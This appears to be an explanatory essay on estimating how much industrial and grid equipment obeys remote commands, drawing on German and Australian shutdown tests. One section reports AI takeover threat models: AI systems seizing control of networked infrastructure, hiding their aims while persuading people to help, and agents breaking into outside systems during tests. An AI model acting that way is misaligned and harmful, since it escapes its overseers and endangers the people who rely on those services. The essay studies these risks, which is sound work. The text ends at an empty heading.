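# Measuring how much of the physical economy can be operated remotely

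## What is remote operation, and why measure it?

Remote operation means changing what a machine does by sending it a command over a network from another place. For example, a water company's operator might raise the pressure in a main from a control room across the county, or a grid operator might order a wind farm to cut its output. Watching a machine from afar does not count. Power, water and pipeline companies have operated equipment remotely for decades, because their sites are far apart and few justify a permanent crew. Factories, mines, farms and ports vary widely in how much they do it.

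The remotely operable share is the fraction of a sector's capacity or output that responds to a remote command without anyone on site taking part. No official statistic measures it. Governments count power stations and tractors but do not record whether a signal from outside can start or stop them, so anyone who wants the figure has to estimate it from tests, surveys and incidents.

### One command, from the control room to the valve

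Suppose a station pumps drinking water to a town, and a valve on the outgoing main limits the pressure in the streets below. The University of Kentucky's *Control Equipment* explains how such parts work in water networks. An operator thirty kilometres away sees that the pressure is low and enters a request for 5 psi (pounds per square inch) more into a supervisory control system (SCADA), software that lets people monitor and command many dispersed sites from one place. The software sends the request over the utility's communications link, which might be radio, fibre, a cellular modem or a satellite.

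An industrial controller at the station receives it. This small, rugged computer reads sensors and drives machinery according to a stored program. Engineers call it a programmable logic controller (PLC). Water utilities often call it a remote terminal unit, but the box is usually a PLC, as *Simplifying SCADA* (Corley 2017) explains.

The controller now has to turn a number into a movement. The valve's setting depends on how tightly a screw compresses a spring, and a small reversible motor turns the screw. A typical motor takes 270 seconds to cover the range from 30 to 300 psi, or 1 psi per second, so the controller closes an electrical contact for five seconds to change the setting by 5 psi. The motor is an actuator, the part of a machine that turns a signal into a physical change. Switches, brakes and the valve itself are also actuators.

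A pressure sensor beyond the valve then sends back a reading as a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps, in proportion to the pressure. On an instrument with a range of 0 to 200 psi, a rise from 60 to 65 psi appears as a rise from 8.8 to 9.2 milliamps. The controller converts the current to a number, which the control room collects the next time it polls the site. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as example polling intervals. Another sensor reports the position of the valve stem, so the operator can check whether the valve moved after the command was sent.

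This equipment is called operational technology, meaning the computers and networks that run physical processes rather than office work.

The remote operator contributes little beyond a target, or set point, which the local controller then acts to reach. The same controller normally starts and stops the pumps automatically. If the link fails, the valve holds its last position. A utility that loses its network therefore cannot make changes remotely, but the water keeps flowing, at least until an adjustment is needed.

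### What counts and what does not

Many networked devices cover only the sensing half of this loop. According to NIST, the sensors in a typical monitoring system generally have no direct connection to any actuator. Readings go to a person, who decides whether to send somebody or switch something on. The industrial internet of things (networked sensors and other devices on industrial equipment) includes many devices like this. For example, a vibration sensor on a pump bearing can alert the maintenance department, but nobody can stop the pump through it.

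The distinction matters for reading adoption figures. Corley, who worked for a company selling SCADA software, wrote that virtually all water and wastewater systems need some degree of remote access and monitoring, "and thus a SCADA system of some type". That may well be right, but we still wouldn't know what fraction of the pumps operators can start from the control room.

Even a pump with a complete command path may be impossible to operate remotely on a given day, because the panel beside it has a two-way switch. When the switch is set to "remote", the controller runs the pump and the buttons on the panel don't work. When it is set to "local", the buttons work and the switch locks the controller out, so commands from the control room have no effect. In the Kentucky design, operators in the control room can see the switch's position, but only someone at the panel can change it. This is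 the simplest form of local override, the ability of people on site to disconnect the network and run or stop the equipment by hand. A survey that recorded only whether the pump had a network connection would count it as remotely operable in either position.

The answer also depends on whether the command is to start, stop or redirect the machine, so a percentage is hard to use if the command isn't stated. Redirecting means giving the machine a different target or destination, as when the operator changes the valve's pressure or a dispatcher sends a driverless truck to another loading point. Suppose the station has four equal pumps. A technician has left one at "local", and another needs somebody to press a reset button on the panel after every shutdown. The control room can stop three pumps but restart only two, so the remotely operable share is 75% for stopping and 50% for starting. If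 the pumps run at a fixed speed, no command can make them run at half speed.

A process may also be easy to stop remotely but hard to restart. Many industrial processes run continuously, and NIST notes that operators often cannot stop and restart their control systems without affecting production. They plan outages days or weeks ahead. Even a remote stop command that works perfectly can therefore lose far more output than the plant would have produced while the command was in force.

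Some equipment fails to respond because a modem has died or somebody entered a wrong setting years ago. The response rate is the fraction of remotely controlled equipment that carries out a command when one is sent. The only way to measure it is to send the command and see what happens.

Remote operation is different from autonomy. A basic pressure valve adjusts itself as water pushes against its spring, with no operator or instructions, but someone has to drive out and turn a screw to change its setting. So a machine can run unattended all day and have a remotely operable share of zero. Industrial autonomous machines, which carry out tasks without a driver or operator on board, can usually be operated remotely, because a dispatch system sends them jobs over a network and can redirect or halt them over the same link. A crane is also remotely operable if its driver directs every lift from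 a remote operations centre, a distant control room that often serves many sites. Equipment counts as remotely operable if it can take commands from a distance, whether a person or a program sends them.

### Interlocks, and machines with no network path

A command that reaches the controller may still not reach the motor, because safety interlocks block an action when conditions are dangerous, regardless of who ordered it. Peel Region (2024), a municipality next to Toronto, requires in a standard drawing for its pumps that motor protection and leak detection not rely on any programmable controller. An overheating motor can therefore shut off even if the control room orders it to keep running, and nobody can prevent that by reprogramming the controller.

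Peel Region's *Pump X VFD Control Schematic 2* (2024) shows the usual arrangement. The hard-wired interlocks sit in series on one circuit, and each has to be fail-safe, so that a fault in the interlock leaves the process in its safe condition. The logic amounts to this:

pump runs = run command AND interlock 1 healthy AND interlock 2 healthy AND so on

Starting the pump requires every term to hold, while a single failed term is enough to stop it. This is largely why a sector's share for stopping will tend to be higher than its share for starting.

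Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants have a more elaborate version, the safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. NIST describes such systems as often independent of the ordinary controls, and engineers historically kept the two physically separate. Some newer designs let them communicate or combine them in one product, and NIST warns that combining them could give a sophisticated attacker access to both. Plants usually also have mechanical backups, such as relief valves, governors and discs that burst when the pressure gets too high. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* similarly calls for robots and driverless vehicles to have hardware limits and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI's decisions.

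Interlocks limit what a remote command can do, but a machine that has them still counts as remotely operable. They respond to heat, pressure and valve position, so they protect against overheating and overpressure but give much less protection against the loss of a service people need. For example, they probably wouldn't block an order to shut down every pump during a large fire, because stopping a pump doesn't endanger its motor.

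Some equipment has no network path at all, such as a valve with a handwheel, a breaker with a lever or a spring-loaded valve set with a screw. NIST counts these manual controls as a safeguard because people can still work the equipment when the digital system is down or compromised, but notes the drawback that somebody may have to travel to the site. Otherwise modern plants still have some manual controls. If the only way to send water to the next district is through a hand-operated valve, operators in the control room can stop the flow but cannot redirect it, even if the pumps are new.

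### Who wants the number

Grid operators have the most practical reason to measure remote operation. They must keep supply and demand balanced from moment to moment. When there is too much power, they resort to curtailment, ordering generators to reduce or stop their output. An operator who counts on cutting 1,000 megawatts but gets only 600 must quickly find the other 400 elsewhere.

Security agencies and regulators worry that an intruder could send any command an operator can. They often have to rely on counts of internet exposure, meaning devices that answer connections from the public internet, which don't measure how much can be operated remotely. They also need to know what would keep running without the network. NIST advises companies to design plants that can switch from full automation to an emergency mode with operators more involved, and then to manual operation. Whether a whole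 sector can realistically follow that advice depends on how much of the sector is now operated remotely.

The remaining group writes about risk from AI and asks whether control of computer networks would bring physical power. The best-known picture comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier's *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (2016), which compares networked sensors to the internet's eyes and ears, actuators to its hands and feet, and the computing in between to its brain. Since a robot is classically defined as something that senses, thinks and acts, Schneier argues that people have been building a world-sized robot without meaning to. In 2023 he extended the argument to large language models, predicting that companies would begin connecting them to sensors and actuators the following year.

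Schneier qualifies this picture heavily in *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, granting that the robot has no central brain and no single goal, and that different people control different parts of it. The same essay describes a nuclear power plant as a computer that produces electricity and is on the internet like everything else. That description skips the steps that matter most for measurement. A plant can be full of computers without accepting outside commands, and a plant that does accept them may have a separate safety system that limits their effect. How much equipment can be operated remotely is an empirical question, and the essay gives no count.

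Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have since made the physical side of the argument more specific. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by RAND's Michael Vermeer in Scientific American, lists four things an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. Two are physical: control of key systems such as weapons or chemical manufacturing, and the ability to carry on without human support. The other two are the objective itself and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a single software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots under hostile control. It counts mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, but not pumps, breakers and valves, many of which already take commands over a network. The question became more current in 2026, when AI agents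 entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic reported such incidents involving its own models in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026).

Sceptics reply that most physical work still involves people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that for many tasks a robot can do 99% of the work, but a person still has to be there for the rest. This is a serious objection to the idea that an AI could soon run an industrial economy alone. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that an AI could stop one, because a remote signal can still shut down a pump that needs a mechanic every month.

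A low share would not settle the argument in the sceptics' favour either. Lee's opponent, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, has written elsewhere that AI systems might plausibly take over and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She treats full self-sufficiency as a further milestone. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* says that many routes to an AI takeover are likely to involve new infrastructure, which a survey of existing equipment would miss. The first stage of the industrial explosion it describes needs hardly any networked actuators, because manual workers do the physical tasks while an AI system follows their work through their phones' cameras and microphones and advises them in real time.

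## How can the remotely operable share be calculated?

Neither side of that argument can cite a figure for a whole economy, because nobody appears to have published one. The closest-sounding figures are estimates of the "Internet economy" as a share of GDP. The University of Denver's *Cyber Risk Extended Report* collects these, and they range from 1.3% in Indonesia to 4.7% in the United States and 8.3% in the United Kingdom. They don't measure remote operation, because online shopping can grow without any more pumps or other equipment being connected. An estimate of remote operation has to start with individual sectors and work upwards, and it needs a denominator.

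### Five answers for one factory

Suppose a factory has two production lines. One makes bulk animal feed on four large machines, all of which head office can stop over the network from another city. The other makes dog biscuits on sixteen small machines that have no network connection. What share of the factory can head office stop?

| Monthly measure | Feed line | Biscuit line | Share head office can stop |
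|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 800 | 7,200 | 10% |
| Number of machines | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Value added | $300,000 | $700,000 | 30% |
| Installed motor capacity | 1,800 kW | 600 kW | 75% |
| Tonnes moved | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

All five answers are correct. A grid operator who wants to shed load quickly needs the 75% figure, because it measures the electrical demand that would disappear. Tonnes work well in a mine or a bulk port, where most of the material is alike, but tonnes of ore can't be added to megawatt-hours of electricity. Machine counts are often the easiest to get, but they give a 450 kW feed mill the same weight as a biscuit oven a twelfth of its size.

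A share calculated from hours worked can fall when a factory automates. If the company automated the feed line so that nobody worked on it, the line would drop out of the calculation and the factory's share would fall from 10% to zero. Measures based on jobs are better suited to estimating how much work still needs people on site.

Value added is the best common unit for comparing sectors. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) defines it as an industry's gross output minus its intermediate inputs, which are the goods and services it buys from other businesses and uses up. The steel in a car is therefore counted once, at the steelworks, and the sectors add up to GDP.

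The weakness of weighting by value added is that it measures money rather than physical importance. Suppose both lines in the factory run on steam from one boiler, which head office can also shut down. The boiler sells nothing, so an accountant would probably assign it no value added, even though stopping it would stop the whole factory.

A reasonable compromise is to measure each sector in a physical unit, such as megawatts for power stations, and to use value added only when combining sectors. This assumes that each unit is worth about the same throughout a sector, which is roughly true of electricity but plainly false of food manufacturing, where a tonne of biscuits is worth much more than a tonne of animal feed.

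### From installed equipment to a working command

Within one sector, the calculation is a chain of three fractions:

remotely operable share = share equipped × share correctly connected × response rate

The share equipped is the fraction of capacity with an actuator that can accept the command over a network. The share correctly connected is the fraction of that equipped capacity whose link is set up properly, with the right address in the control room and the panel switch set to "remote". The response rate applies only to equipment that meets both conditions.

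Suppose 80% of a sector's pumping capacity has networked actuators, 75% of that capacity is correctly connected, and 90% of the connected capacity stops on command. The remotely operable share for stopping is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90, or 54%, and the share for starting has to be calculated separately.

The most common mistake is probably counting the same failure twice. If a test sent a command to every equipped pump, including the badly connected ones, 67.5% would respond. That figure already includes failures caused by bad connections, so multiplying it by 75% again to account for them would give a share of about 41% instead of 54%.

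The fractions also need to use the same unit. If a utility has nine 1 MW generators that respond and one 91 MW generator that doesn't, its response rate is 90% by number and 9% by capacity. A survey that counts generators therefore can't supply one of the fractions if the others are measured in megawatts.

Small errors in the fractions compound when they are multiplied. If each figure in the pumping example could be wrong by 10 percentage points either way, the product could be anywhere from 36% to 77%. But the product can never exceed the smallest fraction. A reliable finding that only 30% of farm machinery had a networked actuator would cap farming's share at 30%, even if nothing were known about connections and responses.

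### Weighting the sectors

The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO, 2024) puts industry at 21.3% of world GDP in 2023, or $19.7 trillion at 2015 prices. Manufacturing made up 78.6% of that, or about 16.7% of world GDP. Mining and utilities together made up the other 4.6 percentage points. According to EFFRA's *Global Industrial Trends and Europe's Position* (2026), a newer edition of UNIDO's report still puts industry at around a fifth of the world economy in 2024.

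Those totals leave out farming, transport and construction. They also combine mining with utilities, although a mine and a power grid may differ greatly in how much of their work can be done by remote command. Manufacturing is 81.0% of industrial value added in Asia and 55.7% in sub-Saharan Africa, so two regions with the same remotely operable share in every sector could still have different overall shares.

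The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US national accounts, which report each sector separately. The mining figure comes from BEA's *Value Added by Industry*, the utilities figure from a companion BEA series, and the farming figure from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product*. The transport figure comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry*, and the GDP total from its *Value Added by Gross Domestic Product*. The manufacturing figure comes from *Manufacturing in the United States*, in which the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a trade association, republishes official data. All the figures below are annual rates for the third quarter of 2025.

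| US sector | Value added ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Share of the five sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2,950 | 9.5% | 58% |
| Transport and warehousing | 1,034 | 3.3% | 20% |
| Utilities | 478 | 1.5% | 9% |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 379 | 1.2% | 7% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 266 | 0.9% | 5% |
| Total | 5,107 | 16.4% | 100% (before rounding) |

Anyone who wants to include building sites should add construction, which the Economic Report of the President puts at 4.5% of GDP in mid-2024.

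The total is the sum of each sector's remotely operable share multiplied by its weight. For illustration, suppose the share that can be stopped remotely were 30% in manufacturing, 20% in transport, 80% in utilities, 40% in mining and 10% in farming. The total would be about 32% of the five sectors' output, or about 5% of GDP, since the five sectors produce only a sixth of GDP. Both figures describe the same machines, though they could be mistaken for conflicting estimates.

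Manufacturing affects the result most. An error of 10 percentage points in its remotely operable share changes the total by almost 6 points, while the same error for utilities changes it by less than 1. Electricity companies probably keep the best records of what they can switch remotely, but even perfect data from them would only slightly reduce the uncertainty in the economy-wide figure.

The same applies within manufacturing. Thomas's *U.S. Production* lists value added in 2025 for 19 branches of US manufacturing. Chemicals are the largest at $498 billion, about a fifth of the total, and clothing and leather are the smallest at $11.5 billion. A mistake about chemical plants therefore counts 43 times as much as an equal mistake about clothing and leather factories.

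Prices can also change the weights when the equipment stays the same. According to BEA data, mining's share of US GDP has ranged from 2.9% in 2008 to 0.7% in 2020. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the value added of US mining rose by 23%. Mining companies can't have added nearly that much machinery in three months, so higher prices probably caused most of the rise. An analyst comparing two years should hold the weights fixed, or a rise in the oil price could be mistaken for wider use of remote control.

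### Why stopping and running give such different answers

A weighted total treats each sector as if it worked alone, but most goods pass through several stages in sequence. For example, a mine digs iron ore, a plant crushes it, a train carries it, a furnace melts it and a mill rolls the steel. Suppose the probability that a stage can be both stopped and run by remote command is 0.6 for each of these five stages and does not depend on the other stages.

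Stopping the flow of steel takes only one stage. The chance that none of the five can be stopped remotely is 0.4 multiplied by itself five times, or about 1%, so:

at least one stage can be stopped = 1 − 0.4^5 = 99%

Running the chain remotely takes all five:

every stage can be run = 0.6^5 = 8%

So an average of 60% across sectors is compatible with being able to halt nearly every such chain and run hardly any of them. The gap widens with longer chains, and with ten stages the chance of being able to run them all falls to 0.6%. For an even chance of running a five-stage chain, each stage would need about an 87% chance of being remotely operable.

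Assuming independence is convenient but often inaccurate, because a company that has modernised its furnace has probably modernised its rolling mill as well. Suppose half of all chains belong to modern companies, where each stage has a probability of 0.9, and half to old-fashioned ones, where each has a probability of 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but the chance of running all five stages rises to 30%, because the modern chains account for nearly all the successes, and the chance of stopping at least one falls to 92%. In the extreme case, where each chain is either entirely remote or entirely manual, both figures are 60%.

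Dependence can also work the other way. If every company automated the same three stages and left the same two to people, the average would again be 60%, but every chain could be stopped remotely and none could be run remotely. Surveys that report only an average for each stage can't distinguish between these cases. That would take data on all the stages of each chain together.

The 99% also needs careful interpretation, because it is the chance of interrupting one chain and an economy has many running side by side. If three furnaces feed the same mill, halting its supply means stopping all three, and with a probability of 0.6 for each, the chance of doing so is only 22%. Stockpiles also delay the effect, so a mill with two weeks of steel in the yard can keep rolling for two weeks after the furnaces stop.

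### Direct control and indirect reach

Generating and delivering electricity accounts for between 1.2% and 1.7% of US GDP, according to DBnomics' *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product*, a copy of BEA data from 2022. If operators could switch off the whole grid remotely, that would add less than two percentage points to the remotely operable share measured by GDP, even though the blackout would affect much more of the economy.

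Economists trace such connections with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The US version includes a "use table", which shows how much of the supply goes to industries as intermediate inputs and how much goes to final users, according to BEA's *The 2020 Annual Update of the Industry Economic Accounts* (2020).

Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of every dollar of output on electricity and 20 cents on steel, and a steelmaker spends 10 cents of every dollar on electricity. Each dollar of cars then uses 2 cents of electricity directly and another 2 cents through the steel (20% of 10 cents), making 4 cents in all. Real industries also buy from one another in loops, since power stations need steel as well. The standard formula sums all the rounds at once:

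x = (I − A)^−1 d

Here A is the table of inputs per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), d is what final users buy, and x is the total output each industry must produce.

The indirect part can be as large as the direct part. NIST put US manufacturing at 11.4% of GDP in 2022, and at about 24% including the value added in its purchases from other industries. National tables can also miss cross-border connections. According to Thomas, about 12.9% of the goods and services that go into US manufactured products come from abroad.

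These tables measure money, which is a poor guide to what happens when an input disappears. The carmaker spends only 2% of the value of its output on electricity, but it cannot make cars without power. Standard input-output models assume that inputs and output move in fixed proportion, so they can reproduce that result if the analyst treats the shortage as a physical limit. However, they would then overstate the damage wherever a plant has its own generator, a stock of parts or another supplier. The tables show which sectors depend on which, but estimating how badly and how soon each would suffer requires engineering data.

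A similar problem affects attempts to infer dependence on networks from spending. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used spending data to examine how much key US infrastructure services rely on information and communications technology. Their spending on this technology grew by more than 27% between 2008 and 2014, about twice as fast as the economy. That is decent evidence of growing reliance, but spending would also rise if a water company bought a better billing system without connecting any more valves to a network.

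Direct and indirect shares should be reported separately, because adding them counts some output twice. Suppose electricity is 2% of an economy's value added and factories are the other 98%. If operators can stop all of the electricity and 30% of the factories by remote command, the direct share is 31.4%. If 90% of factories have no backup power and would stop in a blackout, the indirect share is 88.2%. The two shares add up to an impossible 119.6% because many factories are counted in both. If backup power is equally common in factories with and without remote control, the combined share is about 93%.

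Indirect reach also mainly lets an operator stop equipment. Cutting the power halts a factory, but once power is restored, a person or another system still has to start the machines. An operator who controls only the grid can shut down much of an economy but run almost none of it, so a single figure combining direct and indirect control would overstate how much of the economy can be run remotely.

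### Which evidence deserves the most weight

The best evidence on whether equipment can be operated remotely comes from sending it a real command, which tests the actuator, the connection and the response together. Grid operators in Australia and Germany have done this with shutdown signals. The result holds only for the equipment, command and conditions tested. Such tests are also rare outside the power sector, partly because few factory owners will halt production for one.

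Incidents belong near the top, but only as proof that a share is above zero. When an unplanned or hostile command stops a plant, it shows that remote operation was possible there. But people seldom hear about commands that failed, so incidents are little help in estimating the share's size.

The next method is an audit of installed equipment, in which an engineer walks through a plant to see which valves have motors, trace the wiring and check the position of the switches. This can measure the first two fractions in the chain but not the response rate. Audits also cover only the plants that agreed to them, which may be better run than the rest.

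Surveys of firms reach many more sites, but they depend on what managers believe and on whether the questionnaire separates control from monitoring. Counting every firm equally also skews the results toward small firms. NAM reports that 74% of US manufacturing firms have fewer than 20 employees, but larger firms produce a disproportionate share of output.

A vendor's count is the weakest evidence. Sales figures include devices that replaced old ones or were never installed, and a company that sells connected equipment or security services benefits commercially from a large number. Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026), from a cybersecurity company, covers industrial devices that are visible on the internet. It notes that some newer devices run file-transfer and web servers alongside their industrial protocol, so a count of services could rise even if the number of machines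 does not. The more basic problem is that a device count doesn't give a share without a total to divide it by, since a hundred thousand networked controllers could be most of a sector or a small part of it.

This ranking applies to evidence of similar scope. A careful survey of 5,000 plants is a better guide to a sector than a live test of one pump. An estimate will usually combine sources, perhaps a survey for the share of machines equipped, an audit for the connections and a test for the response rate. It should state the source of each fraction, because a precise response rate does not correct a guess about how many machines have a network connection.

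## When grid operators send a shutdown signal, how much equipment obeys?

In Germany and Australia, roughly half to 86% of the generating equipment legally required to shut down on command does so, depending on the technology and how the operator counts. The share was lower in one older Australian scheme. On some days, solar and wind in both countries produce more power than people can use, so grid operators there have had strong reasons to find out whether equipment shuts down when ordered.

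### Germany's annual check

A February 2025 amendment to the German Energy Industry Act (EnWG) obliged network operators at every level, from local to long-distance, to test once a year whether they can control the generators and storage on their networks. Four companies run the long-distance lines: 50Hertz, Amprion, TenneT and TransnetBW. According to their *Guidelines Contrabillity Check in accordance with § 12 para. 2 d EnWG*, each operator passes its results to the operator upstream, which must check that they are plausible. The four companies then compile a national report and submit it to the federal regulator and the economics ministry by 30 November.

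The first check, in 2025, left out plants smaller than 100 kW. The results appear in TransnetBW's 2026 policy brief *Strom im Überfluss* ("Electricity in Abundance").

| Technology | 100 kW to 1 MW | 1 to 10 MW | Above 10 MW | All sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 60% | 82% | 79% | 73% |
| Wind | 73% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Biomass | 50% | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| Storage | 20% | 27% | 77% | 74% |
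| Conventional | 35% | 37% | 81% | 77% |
| Other | 45% | 54% | 48% | 50% |
| All technologies | 57% | 82% | 78% | not given |

The brief doesn't define these percentages, but they are almost certainly shares of installed capacity. The storage figure is 20% and 27% in the two smaller classes and 77% in the largest, yet 74% overall, so the largest class must have about 94% of the weight in the average. Storage sites above 10 MW are very unlikely to be 94% of all the sites tested, but they could easily hold 94% of the capacity. The same calculation for conventional plants gives the largest class about 91% of the weight. If the percentages were based on the number of sites, the overall storage figure would probably be far below 74%.

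The results also depend on which capacity the operators divided by. TransnetBW writes that around a quarter of the plants that must accept remote commands cannot be controlled, which suggests that the denominator includes all plants with this legal duty, even those whose owners never fitted the equipment. If so, the German figures already cover missing equipment and bad connections as well as failures to respond. It is less clear how the operators treated plants they couldn't test. Counting those as failures would understate how much equipment responds.

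Small plants respond poorly in most rows. The 73% solar total implies that plants under 1 MW make up between about a third and two-fifths of the solar capacity tested. Without them, solar would score about 80%. Biomass shows the opposite pattern, falling from 50% in the smallest class to 30% in the largest. TransnetBW doesn't explain why. Many biomass plants also sell heat, which may make their owners reluctant to let somebody else switch them off, but this is a guess.

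Perhaps the most surprising result is that about a fifth of the capacity of large conventional power stations (those above 10 MW) failed the check. Many of those stations have staff whom the grid operators can telephone to ask for a shutdown, but that isn't remote operation.

TransnetBW uses the results to argue for stricter enforcement, including the financial penalties that the law allows as a last resort, so it has a reason to stress the failures. But the table comes from all four transmission operators, and a grid company gains little from understating what it can control. It needs working controls for ordinary business as well as emergencies. Under the 2025 amendment, when the day-ahead price falls below minus €100 per megawatt-hour, the transmission operators stop selling the output of the controllable plants they market and reduce it in steps instead, which they can only do if the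 plants respond.

The largest gap is equipment below 100 kW. TransnetBW says that the many smaller solar installations have no control equipment that a grid operator can reach, so the 73% figure doesn't represent all German solar power. If half of a country's solar capacity were in plants below 100 kW, and operators could switch off 10% of that half and 73% of the rest, they could switch off about 42% of the total.

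The 2026 check extends to many of these smaller plants, so the solar figure could fall even if no plant got worse. A fair comparison with 2025 would have to use the same size classes. The second national report was due on 30 November 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

### Australia's emergency shutdown of rooftop solar

Australia has tested the small equipment that the first German check left out. On mild, sunny days, rooftop solar panels there can supply so much power that demand on the rest of the grid drops below the level needed to keep it stable. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, then needs a way to cut the output of hundreds of thousands of household systems it doesn't normally control. It calls this the emergency backstop and uses it only as a last resort.

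The command usually reaches homes over the internet. AEMO instructs the local network company, whose server sends a message to the equipment manufacturer's server. That server passes it through the home's internet connection to the inverter, the box that converts the panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current. The inverter then limits how much power leaves the house. Queensland's network companies send an audio-frequency signal along the power lines, and operators control larger solar plants through SCADA.

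AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) brings together the results so far. Early in a scheme, only about 30–50% of the equipment that should be controllable is correctly installed. After two or three years the figure is typically 70–80%. When an operator sends a command to the whole fleet, 70–85% of the correctly installed sites respond. For a mature scheme, the share of all the equipment with a legal duty that responds is therefore:

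lower end: 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%

upper end: 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%

Counting badly installed systems, AEMO puts Australia's response rate at about 50–68%. In a new scheme, the rate would be only 21–43% if correctly installed sites responded equally well. These ranges, rather than Australia's 70–85%, should be compared with Germany's 73% for solar, because the 70–85% figure excludes every badly installed system.

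The 50–68% estimate has two weaknesses. The first fraction mixes units, since Victoria's network companies estimate correct installation by capacity while South Australia's counts sites. The second fraction seems to include some inverters that never received the command. In South Australia's newer scheme, an inverter that loses contact with the server falls back to a low export limit that the installer programmed in advance. AEMO found that 70–75% of correctly installed sites in that scheme responded to the command and another 10–15% fell back to the preset limit. The fallback helps the grid, but it isn't remote operation. Counting only the sites that responded to the command lowers the estimate to 49–60%.

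The response figures also come from just two organisations. By June 2025, only SA Power Networks, which runs South Australia's local power lines, and Synergy, a Western Australian electricity retailer, had sent a command to a whole fleet. Nobody yet knew how equipment in Victoria or Queensland would respond.

### One afternoon in South Australia

On 15 February 2024, two days after a major transmission line fault in Victoria, SA Power Networks responded to a real emergency by cutting back every site it could reach through its newer scheme, flexible exports. AEMO later used smart-meter data, rather than manufacturers' reports, to work out what each part of the fleet had done. Homes and businesses in areas where the scheme was available were generating 11.1 MW at the time.

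| What happened to the generation | MW |
|---|---|
| Exports fell to nearly zero on command | 4.1 |
| Exports fell to the preset limit after the site lost contact | 0.8 |
| The site had passed its connection test but did not respond | 0.8 |
| The site had not passed its connection test | 2.0 |
| The household used the power itself, as the scheme allows | 2.2 |
| The owner had chosen a fixed low limit and exceeded it | 1.0 |
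| The owner had chosen a fixed low limit and kept to it | 0.1 |

(The rows add up to 11.0 because of rounding.)

The command removed 4.1 MW, or 37% of all generation, but the scheme was not designed to stop power that households were using themselves, and the command did not apply to customers on fixed limits. Excluding both, the command stopped 53% of the power it should have. Among sites that had passed their connection test, the figure was 72%. Any of these percentages could be quoted as that afternoon's response rate.

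The household-use row exists because the flexible exports command cuts what a site sends to the grid to zero but lets the panels keep supplying the house. The same communications standard also allows a command to stop generating altogether, which would presumably have removed much of the 2.2 MW too. Nobody had tried that command at scale when AEMO wrote its review.

### Fire drills and storms

SA Power Networks held its first large-scale test on 22 August 2024. AEMO again found that 70–75% of correctly installed sites with flexible exports responded. The test also covered the state's older scheme, under which each household appointed a company, its "relevant agent", to switch the system off when instructed. About 49% of systems in that scheme responded, meaning that their exports fell below 0.48 kW per phase within 50 minutes of the signal.

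The 49% is an overall share, so it is comparable to the 50–68%. The older scheme had no connection test at installation, and SA Power Networks can't tell how many of the systems that didn't respond were ever set up properly. The 49% is also an average across technology providers with very different results. Some got 80–90% of their systems to respond and others only 10–30%, and each provider's rate was similar from one event to the next.

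The same scheme had done worse in a real emergency. In November 2022 a storm cut South Australia off from the rest of the eastern grid while its solar panels were producing more power than it needed. About 30–40% of the older fleet appeared to respond on the days that followed. That is probably an overestimate, because some of those systems may not have been exporting much, and others may have been reacting to raised voltage instead. Inverters cut back when the voltage on their street gets too high, so the network company can reduce solar output by raising the voltage from its own equipment, without contacting any house.

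PV Tech's *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia* (2026) reports the company's view that its ability to switch off household systems helped keep the grid stable in that storm. It may well have helped, but AEMO estimates that at least two-thirds of the reduction needed came from raising the voltage. In an earlier emergency, in March 2021, commands through SCADA removed 17 MW, commands to household systems removed 14 MW, and higher voltage removed 40 MW. An operator may therefore still be able to control solar output when few inverters respond, because raising the voltage at a few well-placed substations can achieve much of the same reduction. Frequent use of this method puts customers' equipment at some risk.

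Western Australia tests more often. Synergy sends a command to its whole fleet twice a year, before the seasons when demand is lowest, and to selected manufacturers' systems every month. It estimates that about 75% of correctly connected sites normally respond. The March 2025 result was lower, at 67% of controllable capacity, or 208 MW, partly because of a fault in the small part of the fleet that Synergy controls through electricity meters. When a test shows a serious problem with one manufacturer's systems, Synergy excludes all of that manufacturer's capacity from its expected response until the problem is fixed. AEMO couldn't verify Synergy's rates as it did South Australia's, because it has no access to household meter data in Western Australia.

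SA Power Networks scheduled a much larger drill for 25 August 2026. According to PV Tech, it was to reduce about 100,000 household systems to zero output for less than an hour. The company wanted to check that the systems could be switched off, that the relevant agents acted quickly and that everything reconnected afterwards. It expected the average household to lose about 1.5 kWh, or 150 MWh across the fleet. That implies an average reduction of more than 150 MW, compared with the roughly 4 MW removed by the whole flexible-exports command in February 2024.

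No response rate from that drill appears to be public yet. AEMO recommends keeping internet-based systems switched off for at least 60 to 90 minutes because many respond late. A shorter test could understate the response rate by counting slow inverters as unresponsive.

The state soon had another reason to use its controls. *South Australia cuts rooftop solar after storm sparks power outages* (2026) reports that a storm badly damaged transmission lines on the Eyre Peninsula in November 2026, and that the government declared a state of emergency.

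### Why equipment does not respond

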